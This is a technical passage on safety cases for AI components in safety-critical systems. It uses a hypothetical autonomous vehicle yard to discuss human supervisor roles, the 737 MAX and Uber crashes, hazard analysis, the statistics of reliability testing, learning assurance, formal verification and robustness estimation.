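Safety engineers say that an applicant "credits" a person with an action when the safety case counts that action as a protection. By multiplying the two miss rates, the yard's owner credits the supervisor with stopping the vehicle in 99 of every 100 cases that the AI misses. A credited action needs a description precise enough for a test to prove it wrong. With some further invented details, the yard's might read like this:

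| Item | What the yard's safety case states |
|---|---|
| What to notice | A person, vehicle or object in the path of a vehicle that has not begun to brake |
| Cues | The live camera picture only; no alarm sounds when the AI misses something |
| Time | 3 seconds from the obstacle's appearance on the screen to pressing the stop button |
| Authority | May stop any vehicle on suspicion, without asking permission |
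| Training | Has driven a yard vehicle manually and practises on recordings of real AI misses every six months |
| Workload | Watches at most two moving vehicles, has no other duties and takes a break every hour |

The vehicle travels at 4 metres per second, and its camera picks up an obstacle 20 metres ahead. An emergency stop takes 4 metres, so the brakes must engage within 16 metres, or 4 seconds. The video reaches the supervisor half a second late, and the stop command takes another half second to reach the vehicle, which leaves the supervisor 3 seconds to react.

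However, the AI normally starts braking 10 metres from an obstacle, or 2.5 seconds after the obstacle comes into view. A supervisor who waits to see whether the vehicle will brake finds out at 3 seconds that it has not and must press the button by 3.5 seconds, which leaves half a second to respond. To use the full 3 seconds, the supervisor would have to stop the vehicle for every obstacle, 100,000 times a year, and the AI would have little left to do. The supervisor's miss rate of 1 in 100 came from a test of searching for every obstacle, so it is almost no evidence of how reliably the supervisor can judge in half a second that a vehicle has failed to brake. Slowing the vehicles to 2 metres per second would help a good deal, because the supervisor would then have 3.5 seconds instead of half a second.

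Adelard breaks the handling of an AI error into steps. Problem detection is the concern that something may be wrong, and it depends greatly on the operator's experience. Error detection is the realisation that there is an error, even if nobody yet knows the cause. An operator who cannot deal with it alone has to tell someone who can. Investigation and explanation then locate the cause, error control stops the error from doing more harm, and error correction changes the system so that the error doesn't happen again.

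In a control room these steps might take hours. The yard's supervisor has half a second to get from the first concern to control, so there is no time for confirmation, and an engineer has to provide the explanation afterwards. The specification therefore allows stopping on suspicion. Adelard wants operators to challenge the system when they feel the need, even if an investigation then finds no fault. If the yard's manager counts unnecessary stops against the supervisors, they will learn to wait until they are certain, even though the specification gives them the authority to stop sooner.

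### A pilot response that crews did not deliver

On the Boeing 737 MAX, the credited response was documented and had been tried in a simulator. The software involved was conventional, not AI. The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) moved the stabiliser, a surface on the tail, to push the aircraft's nose down when a sensor showed the wing meeting the air at too steep an angle. A false reading from one sensor could trigger it. If the pilots trimmed the nose back up and the reading stayed high, MCAS pushed the nose down again after five seconds.

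According to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), Boeing classed unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as "major". It assumed that pilots would readily recognise the movement, counter it with the ordinary controls and immediately trim away the extra force. It also assumed that if the movement continued, they would follow the memorised procedure for a runaway stabiliser. These assumptions were consistent with FAA rules and guidance, and Boeing used them on all its models.

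Boeing's simulator tests moved the stabiliser directly, without simulating the faulty sensor that would have caused the movement. The test pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the control column grow heavier and noticed the nose dropping. In the real failure, the sensor's false reading also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the column to warn of a stall, and alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The crews had to work out which of several procedures to follow first.

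Three crews met this failure, and each handled it differently. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018, the captain used the cut-out switches to turn off the electric trim after several activations, turned it back on, saw the problem return, then turned it off for good and landed safely. On the same aircraft's next flight, another crew countered more than 20 activations in six minutes without using the switches, but did not fully counter the last few. All 189 people on board died. In March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines crew appears to have used the switches, but the aircraft remained out of trim and they had to keep pulling on the column. The data suggest that the electric trim was on again shortly before the crash, which killed 157 people.

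AIN's *Test Assumptions Faulty During 737 Max Design, Says NTSB* (2019) quotes NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt describing a gap between these assumptions and how the pilots in the two accidents responded. The NTSB's account of what happened in the cockpits was provisional because it relied on preliminary accident reports. Its criticism of the simulator tests is better supported, because Boeing itself described the tests to the investigators.

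The assumed response also affected how strict the equipment requirements were, because the FAA's method allows major failures to be far more frequent than catastrophic ones. If Boeing had assumed that some crews would not recover, it might have had to class the activation as catastrophic, and a design that depended on a single sensor would probably not have been acceptable. Assuming that the pilots would recover thus lowered the requirements on the system whose failures they had to handle. The yard's owner could make the same mistake by classing a missed obstacle as minor because the supervisor will stop the vehicle, and then accepting a poor detector because of that classification.

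The NTSB recommended that manufacturers consider every alert that could accompany a failure, and that the FAA develop validated methods for checking assumptions about pilots. It noted that a joint FAA-industry study had found in 2002 that no method existed for estimating the probability of human error with a particular design, but thought better methods had probably appeared since. The FAA's 2024 guidance still treats estimating that probability as infeasible.

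### Approving, supervising and taking over

How quickly a person must respond depends on their role. Someone who approves each action is prompted every time and can often set the pace. Gaube and colleagues give the example of an AI tool that highlights suspected bleeding on a head scan for a clinician to review before deciding on treatment. If the clinician does nothing, the AI's suggestion has no effect. But the tool can miss bleeding, and checking only the areas it highlights would not reveal this, so the patient's safety still depends on someone searching the whole scan.

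Adelard uses "human-in-the-loop" to describe an arrangement in which a person mediates all or key decisions, and considers it the most realistic one for nuclear uses. It warns that this may not suit rapid decisions or large volumes of data. For example, a yard supervisor could reasonably approve each restart after a stop, but not each act of braking.

A person who supervises has a harder job, because the AI acts unless someone stops it and the supervisor gets no prompt to look at the right moment. Adelard expects oversight of very autonomous systems to shrink to reviewing logs and making periodic checks, which may help prevent later accidents but won't stop one already in progress.

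Taking over on request sounds more comfortable, since the person can attend to something else until the system issues a request. UN Regulation 157 gives drivers about ten seconds to take over. But the system can issue a request only when it detects a problem, such as a dirty camera or the end of its mapped route. It will not issue one for a pedestrian it has failed to detect. Gaube and colleagues therefore treat error detection as more demanding than handover. They treat what they call synergy as more demanding still, because the person must override the AI's wrong outputs and leave its correct ones alone. The pair may then perform better than either would alone.

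One employee may do all of these jobs in a single shift. The yard's supervisor watches moving vehicles, approves restarts and drives a vehicle remotely when it gets stuck. Each task needs its own specification and tests, because results from one role may not hold in another. *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (Hughes and Habli, 2026) sorts 53 experimental papers on human-AI teams into five kinds of team and questions whether findings carry over between them. It groups teams by features such as leadership and how far members depend on each other, not by safety role, so it gives a reason for caution but doesn't measure how much performance changes between roles.

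### Three claims about an AI component

An applicant can sometimes require less of the person by justifying the AI component on other grounds. Adelard sets out three claims that could justify using one: its failure is tolerable, something else prevents the harm, or its use removes greater risks.

If the applicant claims that failure is tolerable, nobody has to catch the AI's errors, because no output would cause a hazard. Something other than the AI has to guarantee this, such as conventional software that caps a value or a physical stop that keeps a valve from opening too far. The yard's vehicles might qualify if they were too light and slow to hurt anyone. People can still undermine the claim by acting on what the AI tells them. For example, an AI that only analyses plant logs cannot shut down a reactor, but an operator who believes its diagnosis might do something unsafe. Adelard argues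 that safe limits alone don't justify using AI, since a random number generator inside the same limits would be just as harmless.

The yard currently argues that something else prevents the harm. Automatic monitors can prevent some of it, but if conventional software could determine the right output for every input, the developer would use that software instead of the AI. The last check therefore tends to fall to a person, who then needs everything in the yard's specification. The person also needs to know what counts as a failure, which may be unclear if the requirements are broadly worded. A supervisor told to stop a vehicle that "behaves unsafely" has to decide whether passing 40 centimetres from a worker is unsafe.

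The claim that AI removes greater risks depends on a comparison with the alternative. A robot that works in a radioactive area spares a person the exposure, but part of that benefit is lost if the robot gets stuck and someone has to go in to fetch it. The applicant must count this retrieval as part of the human's role. Adelard also considers AI that checks an operator's decisions but leaves the operator the final say. This could reduce mistakes in monotonous work, but operators who rely on the check may gradually lose the skill that the safety argument depends on.

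Suppose human drivers failed to brake for 20 obstacles in 100,000, and the yard's new system fails to brake for five. The system fails a quarter as often, but a British nuclear inspector would still ask whether slower vehicles or better lighting could reasonably reduce the five. An applicant can use different claims for different hazards. It may be tolerable for a vehicle in the yard to nudge an empty pallet, but something must stop a vehicle that approaches a person.

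### A hazard analysis of the yard

The owner needs a method that covers both the people and the machines to find out what could prevent the supervisor from stopping a vehicle. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), developed by Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, treats safety as a control problem. Analysts start with commands that would be unsafe in some situation, rather than with parts that break, and then ask why a person or machine might give them.

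Analysts first identify the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. The loss here is death or injury, and the hazard is a vehicle moving towards a person who is too close for it to stop in time. They then draw the control loops. The AI receives camera images and commands the brakes. The supervisor receives the video, the AI's detections and each vehicle's operating mode, and can send a stop or restart command. The yard manager uses incident reports and delivery times to set speed limits and decide how many vehicles each supervisor watches.

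Everyone in these loops acts on their beliefs about what they are controlling. The supervisor has beliefs about the AI, such as whether it has detected the person by the gate and whether it has control of the brakes. If one of these beliefs is wrong, even a competent and attentive supervisor may do the wrong thing.

STPA recognises four ways in which a command can be unsafe. It may be missing, be given in the wrong situation, come at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or last too long or too short a time. For the yard, the analysis might produce the following:

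| Command | Missing | In the wrong situation | At the wrong time | For the wrong duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI brakes | Does not brake for a person in the path | Brakes hard with another vehicle close behind | Starts braking less than 4 metres from the person | Releases the brakes while the person is still there |
| Supervisor stops a vehicle | Does not stop it when the AI has missed a person | Stops it on a crossing as a lorry approaches | Presses the button after the last safe moment | Cancels the stop before the person is clear |
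| Supervisor restarts a vehicle | Leaves it blocking an emergency exit | Restarts it with someone kneeling by a wheel | Restarts it before the AI is ready | Does not apply |
| Manager assigns vehicles | Leaves a vehicle unwatched during a break | Gives one supervisor too many vehicles | Adds a vehicle without a briefing | Keeps a supervisor on watch for too long |

The analysts then look for causal scenarios, which explain how each unsafe command could come about. The most important case to explain is the supervisor's failure to stop a vehicle when the AI has missed a person.

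Over-reliance is the obvious candidate hazard. The AI misses 100 obstacles a year, so each of five supervisors would encounter about 20, or one in every 11 shifts. Between those misses, the supervisor sees the vehicle brake every time and learns to expect it. Adelard notes that people who have mostly seen an AI handle easy inputs may assume it works equally well on all inputs, and that their trust can persist after its performance declines. Later experiments will have to measure how large the effect is.

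The owner might respond by adding an alert that sounds when the AI is unsure, but this can cause alarm fatigue, in which people stop responding to alarms because most are false. If the alert sounds 40 times a shift and only one in 400 is real, a supervisor hears a real one every ten shifts. Adelard warns that operators may come to ignore even genuine alarms from such a system.

Mode confusion occurs when a person believes that a system is in a different operating mode from the actual one. Suppose a yard vehicle stays in remote-driving mode after a manual stop, and its designers have disabled the AI's braking in that mode. The supervisor presses restart, assumes that the AI is back in control and turns to another screen. The AI may then detect the next person correctly and still not brake.

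A handover can also come too late. When a vehicle sends a request for help with a dirty camera, its supervisor may be busy with another vehicle and needs time to understand the scene before steering or stopping. Later work on human performance will have to measure this delay. The specification should count it from the moment of the request, so that it includes the time before the supervisor is ready.

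The hardest scenario to guard against is a wrong output that looks plausible. The yard's display draws a box around each object the AI detects. Suppose it draws one around a crouching worker and labels it "pallet, clear of path". The supervisor sees the box, assumes the AI has recognised the worker and waits for the vehicle to steer around them. Adelard points out that an observer can't always distinguish an AI fault from normal operation. Paying more attention helps only if the supervisor has information besides the AI's output, which the camera picture provides here.

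Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, offer a related way of finding such scenarios. They map every point where a person and an AI exchange information and ask a set of questions about each, such as whether a small change in the input would greatly change the output, and whether the person uses the output as the designer intended. In their invented air traffic example, an AI recommends a landing order that keeps changing or that the controller cannot understand in time. The controller may then ignore the AI or accept its advice without understanding it. The paper shows how to apply the questions but does not test whether analysts who use them find more hazards.

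A component-by-component analysis would miss several of these scenarios. In a failure modes and effects analysis, engineers list each possible failure of each part and trace its effects upwards. For the yard, one line might read "detector misses obstacle; supervisor stops vehicle" and another "supervisor misses obstacle; detector brakes". Each line relies on the other protection working. Neither shows that the detector's good record makes the supervisor less attentive, or that low sun may cause both to fail. The mode confusion scenario would not appear, because no part has failed. AI adds a further problem, according to Adelard, because engineers cannot list all the ways a learned component may fail. A careful team could add human errors and shared causes to a conventional analysis, but the method does little to prompt this.

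STPA is limited too, because it produces no probabilities. It cannot show whether the supervisor misses 1 in 100 of the AI's failures or half of them, or whether mode confusion matters more than fatigue. Analysts also cannot use it to determine when they have found every scenario, and two teams may produce different lists. Adelard recommends looking at a system through several kinds of model, including task analysis and control relationships, and says that researchers have yet to assemble a broad set of prompts for AI faults. The number needed for the yard's safety case will have to come from tests, and the analysis supplies a list of conditions for them, such as a crouching worker with a misleading label, a restart after a manual stop and the last hour of a night shift.

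### The Uber test vehicle

Several of these scenarios occurred together in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018, when an Uber test vehicle struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. An automated driving system was in control, and a safety driver sat behind the wheel. According to the NTSB, which investigated the crash, Uber had defined part of the driver's role in writing. Safety drivers had to watch the road and the system, keep their hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake, and take control in an emergency. Their three-week training included staged encounters with pedestrians who crossed outside crosswalks.

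These instructions relied on operators to recognise an emergency themselves. To avoid violent reactions to false alarms, Uber had programmed the system to delay emergency braking for one second after it identified a hazard, while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. The system gave no alert during that second. It would then brake fully, within its set limits, if this could still prevent a collision. Only if it could not would the system sound an alert and begin to slow gently. The operator was therefore the main protection in an emergency.

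| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Travelling at about 44 mph | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Detects the woman and classes her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Switches between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle"; does not predict a collision | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency and holds back braking | Looking down until about 1 second before impact |
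| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gentle slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Releases control to the driver | Starts to steer |

The driver braked 0.7 seconds after the impact. The woman had been in clear view from 5.6 seconds before it, and the NTSB found that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe. The driver's phone was streaming a television show, and she had spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down at the console. She had completed the same route 73 times in automated mode. On the previous lap, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds at a stretch on the same section of road without incident.

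The driving system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. It tracked the woman until the impact, but discarded the record of her movement each time it reclassified her. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks, though test drivers told investigators that they met such pedestrians routinely. The car would have appeared to the driver to be travelling normally along a familiar road. An attentive driver could have seen the woman, but would have had to work out from the road alone that the car was not going to stop.

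Uber had also removed protections that made the driver's job less critical. Until autumn 2017, a second operator sat in the car to record events. After a new tablet simplified the recording, Uber gave both jobs to one person so that it could run more cars. The Volvo's factory-fitted collision warning and emergency braking switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two systems' radars might have interfered with each other and the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed ideal sensors, so the results may overstate what the braking would have achieved that night.

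After the crash, Uber restored the second operator, monitored operators' attention in real time and left Volvo's emergency braking active. Each car already had an inward-facing camera, and between April 2017 and February 2018 managers reviewing the recordings caught 18 operators breaking the rule against using phones. Managers seldom reviewed them, usually only after someone reported a possible violation, and kept no record of how often they did, so a violation rate can't be calculated from the 18 cases. Before relying on a single operator, Uber could have used these recordings to measure how much of the time its operators watched the road.

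## Testing and verifying the AI component

The yard's calculation uses a miss rate of 1 in 1,000 for the AI component. That figure came from a test, so a certifier will want to know how many obstacles the test contained and how closely they resembled those in the yard. Trials are the most direct way to measure a failure rate. Developers can also control how they build a network, prove how it behaves on certain inputs, or estimate its stability from its output scores. These methods do not replace trials, but some of them make trial results easier to believe.

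### How many trials a claim needs

Suppose that a detector misses each obstacle with probability p, independently of the others. The probability that it handles n obstacles in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim a miss rate below p with 95% confidence, the tester makes the test long enough that a detector with a rate of p or worse would have at most a 5% chance of passing:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

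Showing with 95% confidence that the AI component misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 encounters requires 2,995 test encounters without a miss. The rule of three approximates this number as 3/p, where p is the miss rate to be ruled out. Each miss during the test raises the number of encounters needed.

| Rate to support at 95% confidence | Encounters with no misses | With one miss | With two misses | Time for the yard's fleet to meet that many obstacles, no misses |
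|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 300 | about 470 | about 630 | 1 day |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | about 4,700 | about 6,300 | 11 days |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 300,000 | about 474,000 | about 630,000 | 3 years |

The 95% confidence level means that the test would wrongly pass a detector whose performance is exactly at the limit one time in 20. It is not the probability that this detector is good enough. Finding that probability would take a Bayesian calculation, which requires a starting belief about the detector.

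A detector whose true miss rate is exactly 1 in 1,000 will almost always fail the 3,000-encounter test. To pass nine times out of ten, it would have to miss only about 1 obstacle in 28,000. A developer might retrain the detector after each failure and try again with fresh data. If ten successive versions all have a miss rate of 1 in 1,000, there is a 40% chance that at least one passes by luck, so the certifier needs to see the failed attempts too.

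### How the assumptions break

The formula assumes independent trials. A camera that records ten frames a second produces 3,000 images in five minutes, and one stationary pallet may appear in all of them. Counting encounters instead of frames helps but may not be enough. Suppose the testers record 50 encounters at each of 60 places in the yard, and at any given place the detector either detects the object every time or misses it every time. The 3,000 encounters then amount to only 60 independent trials, which can support a claim that the miss rate is below about 1 in 20, but not a stronger one.

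The trials must also resemble the encounters in service. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) defines a network's error rate by adding up the inputs it gets wrong, each weighted by its probability of arising in service. Engineers call these weights the operational profile, and they depend on the yard rather than the network. This error rate is the same measure as the probability of failure on demand in IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety.

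Distribution shift is a change in the inputs between test and service. Suppose that 300 of the 3,000 test encounters happened at night and that the detector handled every obstacle. The whole test supports a failure rate of at most 1 in 1,000 for that mix of day and night, but the night encounters alone support only a limit of 1 in 100. If three in ten encounters in December happen at night, the same test rules out only rates above 3 in 1,000 for that month. The owner could fix this by testing 3,000 night encounters.

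A new kind of obstacle is a more serious problem. If the yard buys a machine that the testers didn't include, and it accounts for 1 in 200 encounters, there is no evidence of how well the detector handles it. In the worst case, the detector misses it every time, and the overall miss rate rises to about 6 in 1,000. A monitor that flags unfamiliar inputs during operation may limit the harm, but the original test no longer supports the claimed miss rate.

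Adelard points out that test data in the same proportions as in service give confidence that performance will carry over, but contain few plant faults or sensor failures, which is often when people rely on the AI most. It suggests including extra examples of cases where an AI failure would be especially hazardous. If the yard's testers do this, they can't use the raw average as the service failure rate. They have to measure each group separately and weight the results by how often each group occurs in service.

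The test result also applies only to the exact network tested. To fit a finished network on small hardware, developers often remove connections (pruning) or store its numbers less precisely (quantisation). According to *Towards certifiable AI in aviation* (Bello, Geißler and colleagues, 2024), developers freeze the network after this step, and any further change reopens the entire qualification process. Replacing the vehicles' cameras would leave the network unchanged but alter every image it receives, so the owner would again need new evidence.

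Each trial needs a correct answer to compare with the AI's output. Adelard expects that in most applications a person must either label the test case beforehand or review the output, which is impractical on a large scale. At 30 seconds per encounter, 300,000 encounters would take 2,500 hours. If the labellers miss 1 obstacle in 500 and the detector misses the same ones, the detector will appear perfect.

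Testers of conventional software can run fewer tests by concentrating on boundary values, such as the speed at which a limiter should engage. If the program works on both sides of the boundary, its structure gives them reason to expect that it also works further away. Adelard explains that this reasoning may fail for AI. Testers may be unable to locate the boundary between "person" and "pallet" among all possible images, and AI algorithms have shown defects far from any expected edge case.

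### Why testing cannot reach the rarest failures

The number of trials needed to verify a failure rate grows in proportion to the rarity of the failure. By the rule of three, verifying aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours with 95% confidence would take three billion hours without a failure.

Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA examined whether software engineers could avoid this in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). Extrapolating from the falling failure rate as developers fix faults still required far too much testing. Running several separately written programs and multiplying their failure rates depends on the programs failing independently, and Butler and Finelli concluded that no experiment could establish independence at such low rates. The yard's owner also assumes that the AI and the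 supervisor fail independently, but their failure rates are high enough to make an experiment possible.

In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini argued that if a system has run for a thousand hours without failure, and there is no other evidence about it, the chance that it will run for another thousand without failure is only about even. They also considered evidence from development methods, similar products and mathematical proof, and judged that these could add some confidence but could not justify claiming a failure probability as low as one in a billion.

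Regulators accept development assurance for critical aircraft software partly because a carefully developed program might contain no serious faults. Bensalem and colleagues consider this "possible perfection" unlikely for machine learning, because people easily find failures in neural networks. Certifying a learned component therefore depends more on its measured failure rate than certifying conventional software does.

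Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND applied the calculation to cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show at 95% confidence that autonomous cars did no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of continuous driving at 25 mph. Estimating the fatality rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. They concluded that developers could not prove the cars safe by test driving alone before putting them on sale.

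Commercial fleets have since driven enough miles to weaken part of this argument. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano et al., 2025), a study by researchers at the robotaxi company Waymo, reported 96% fewer vehicle-to-vehicle intersection crashes involving an injury than the human benchmark over that distance, all driven without a human driver. Injuries are common enough to compare at that mileage, but deaths are too rare, since the fleet had driven only about a fifth of Kalra and Paddock's smaller figure. The miles also accumulated after deployment and across changes in software and cities, so they are not one long test of an unchanged system.

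The yard's detector has a much easier target. The owner can test a claim of 1 in 1,000 in a few weeks, but testing the joint target of 1 in 100,000 directly would take three years without an unhandled obstacle. Adelard judges that testing cannot feasibly demonstrate the reliability that safety systems typically require. That is right for an AI component that must meet that requirement alone, but too pessimistic for one that needs only modest reliability within a larger system.

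### Learning assurance

Learning assurance adapts development assurance to machine learning. EASA sets out the process in Issue 02 of its Concept Paper (2024), which is guidance, not yet a rule. The process is meant to show that a model performs as intended on data it has not seen (generalisation) and copes with disturbances and adverse conditions (robustness).

Engineers often draw conventional development as a V that runs down from requirements to design and code, then back up through successive tests. EASA's process is W-shaped because the developer first trains and tests a model, then turns it into software or hardware for the real equipment and tests that too.

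The developer first translates the system's operational domain into measurable parameters for the AI component, each with a range. EASA includes sensor characteristics among these parameters, such as image contrast and blur from a vibrating camera. The range of one parameter may depend on the value of another. For example, the yard's domain might include fog only when its vehicles are moving slowly.

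The next requirements cover where the data came from, how accurately people label them, how the developer prevents corruption, and whether the data are complete and representative. To check completeness, the developer can divide the domain into cells and count the examples in each. With ten parameters at five levels each, there are nearly 10 million cells, and most will be empty. EASA also expects the performance tests to cover every pair of parameters, which here requires a manageable 1,125 combinations of values. But testing pairs can miss failures that involve three parameters. For example, the detector might handle a grey trolley against a grey wall, and either of them in low sun, yet fail when all three occur together.

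EASA managed a research project, MLEAP, to find concrete ways of showing that data are representative and that models generalise and are robust. Based on its findings, the Concept Paper states that assessing completeness takes several methods, chosen case by case, and usually a lot of expert judgement.

The developer then divides the data into three sets, using the training set to adjust the network and the validation set to compare versions, and keeping the test set aside until the end. In safety-related applications, EASA wants no data point in the test set to appear in the other two. Neighbouring video frames count as different data points even though they are nearly identical, so the yard's developer should divide the recordings by day or location, not by frame.

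During training, the developer records the choice of model, the learning algorithm and the results, and shows that the process is reproducible. EASA also asks for a generalisation bound, which limits how much worse the model could perform in operation than it did in development. One classic bound is:

gap < √[(d × ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ)) / N]

Here N is the number of training examples, d is the VC dimension (a measure of how flexible the family of models is), and δ is the accepted chance that the bound is wrong. If d is 1 million and N is 10 million, the gap could be as large as 55 percentage points. Reducing it to 0.1 points would take about 17 trillion examples. EASA acknowledges that such bounds are often too loose for large networks. It suggests bounds based on a large test set instead, which again depend on the number of trials.

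The developer then tests the network on the independent test set and uses the measured performance in the system's safety assessment. EASA warns that if the result is poor and the developer improves the data or training, the test set may no longer be valid and a new one may be needed. Further tests cover small disturbances such as sensor noise, adverse conditions such as snow, inputs from outside the domain, and adversarial inputs, which are designed to make the network fail.

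In the second half of the W, the developer converts the model to run on the target hardware and checks that the conversion has not harmed its behaviour. The developer then repeats the performance tests on that hardware, and afterwards reviews whether the data covered the domain and whether the tests covered all the requirements.

Two developers could follow all these steps and still produce detectors with different failure rates, one missing 1 obstacle in 1,000 and the other 1 in 100. No formula converts good data management into a failure rate. Conventional development assurance doesn't produce one either, but regulators have decades of service experience with software developed that way. For AI, the Institution of Engineering and Technology's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024) finds no generally agreed norms for good safety practice. Learning assurance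 is mainly useful because it supports the assumptions behind the trials. It lets a certifier see why the test data resemble the yard, whether they are independent of the training data, and whether the network on the vehicle is the one that passed.

### Mathematical proof

Formal verification uses proof instead of sampling. A tool takes the network's weights, a defined set of inputs and a property, and tries to determine whether the property holds for every input in the set. If the property doesn't hold, the tool may find a counterexample.

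Many neural networks consist of neurons that output the weighted sum of their inputs if it is positive and zero otherwise. For any fixed set of neurons at zero, the network is a linear function, which a solver can analyse exactly. However, 300 neurons allow up to 2³⁰⁰ such sets, so a verification tool has to rule out large groups of them at once.

In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) used an automated tool to check properties of the neural networks in an experimental version of ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system used 45 networks of 300 neurons each, with inputs such as the distance, direction and speed of the other aircraft. One property was that the networks must not advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. The researchers proved this property for the networks they checked and found counterexamples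 to some other properties. For the ranges of inputs it covers, such a proof is stronger evidence than any number of trials.

Exact verification becomes impractical as networks grow. Levy and Perl (2026) put the limit at a few thousand neurons. Other tools calculate bounds slightly wider than the network's true range of outputs. If every output within those bounds is safe, the property holds. Otherwise, the result may be inconclusive. Bensalem and colleagues reported in 2023 that these tools could handle networks of up to about 10,000 neurons.

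Some recent benchmarks are much larger. VNN-COMP, an annual competition for verification tools, added VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, in 2022 and was still using it in 2025. The problems range from changing one pixel to slightly changing every pixel, and the smaller changes are easier to verify. The size of a verified network therefore means little without the size of the input region that the proof covers.

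In the yard, a tool might prove that no small change in brightness would make the detector miss the trolley in one photograph, but each new photograph would need its own proof. Nobody can define the set of all images that contain a person, so the tool cannot prove that the detector would find the person in every such image. ACAS Xu was better suited to this kind of proof because its inputs were a few physical quantities. EASA considers formal methods promising for robustness but says they currently appear limited to local evaluations. Even a valid proof about the network's mathematics may not hold exactly on the vehicle if its processor rounds numbers differently.

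### Estimating robustness from scores

Levy and Perl propose two statistical tools, RoMA and its extension gRoMA, for networks too large to verify formally. RoMA estimates how likely a random disturbance is to change the network's output for one input. It needs only the network's outputs, so an independent body could test a commercial model without seeing its weights.

The tester starts with an image and produces many copies with random disturbances up to a fixed size. The network gives each copy a confidence value for every possible label, and RoMA records the highest value for a wrong label. It then uses the Anderson-Darling test to check whether these values follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). If they don't, it rescales them with a Box-Cox transformation and tests them again. Once the values fit, RoMA calculates how much of the curve lies above the failure threshold.

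Suppose that 1,000 copies give wrong-label values with an average of 0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.06, and that the threshold is 0.50. The threshold is five standard deviations above the average, so RoMA would estimate a failure rate of about 1 in 3.5 million. Counting 1,000 successes would support only about 1 in 330. The difference comes entirely from the assumption that the bell curve continues beyond the observed values. The Anderson-Darling test can show whether the curve fits those values, but it provides little evidence about the tail.

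gRoMA extends the estimate to a whole category of images. It draws random examples, runs RoMA on those that the network classifies correctly, and averages the results. It then uses Hoeffding's inequality to add a margin for having sampled only some images. The inequality makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution, which makes it dependable but very conservative. With 3,000 images at 95% confidence, the margin is about 2.2 percentage points, so gRoMA could not certify a rate below about 1 in 45. The same number of failure-free trials would support 1 in 1,000.

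Levy and Perl illustrate the method with an automatic braking system and a target failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per operating hour. They note that Hoeffding's inequality lets a developer calculate in advance the sample size needed for 99% confidence. For this target, it is about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images, more than any developer could collect. The example also compares an hourly target with a failure probability per disturbed image, although a camera may take 100,000 images in an hour. It includes no measured results for a braking system.

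Levy and Perl also suggest dividing the risk between conditions such as glare and a scratched lens, weighting each by how often it occurs. The yard could do this without RoMA. If glare affects 5% of encounters, the detector could miss 1 obstacle in 100 in glare and 1 in 2,000 otherwise, and its overall miss rate would still be just below 1 in 1,000.

The strongest evidence for RoMA is a comparison with exact counting on networks of about 300 neurons, including ACAS Xu. Levy and Perl report that the two methods differed by less than 1%, and that RoMA took under 16 minutes while exact counting took hours. In a separate test on a language model with typing errors, RoMA estimated 94.44% robustness against a true value of 94.61%, even though the scores had failed the normality test. These results are good for measuring robustness to the nearest percentage point, but are of little use for failure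 rates of 1 in 1,000 or below, where an error of 0.17 points is larger than the whole rate. Levy and Perl say that a case that fails the normality test cannot receive a formal certificate. The developer must then narrow the range of disturbances or count exhaustively.

RoMA uses a network's confidence values to measure how close the network is to changing its answer. It doesn't treat a value of 0.8 as an 80% chance of being correct, so it is compatible with Adelard's warning against treating confidence values as probabilities or using them in reliability calculations, as long as the result is presented as a measure of stability. Entering the result in the safety case as the detector's miss rate would go against that warning. gRoMA leaves out images that the network gets wrong to begin with, so if the yard's detector confidently labels a crouching worker as a pallet, that error would not affect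 the score.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses a model's scores to produce a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 99%. This probability is called the coverage. Vovk, Gammerman and Shafer (2005) set out the theory in *Algorithmic Learning in a Random World*.

The developer collects n labelled examples not used in training, called the calibration set, and scores each one by how badly the model's output fits the true label. The score is often 1 minus the model's confidence in that label. The developer sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the one at position 0.99 × (n + 1), rounded up, as the cut-off. For each new image, the prediction set contains every label that scores at or below the cut-off.

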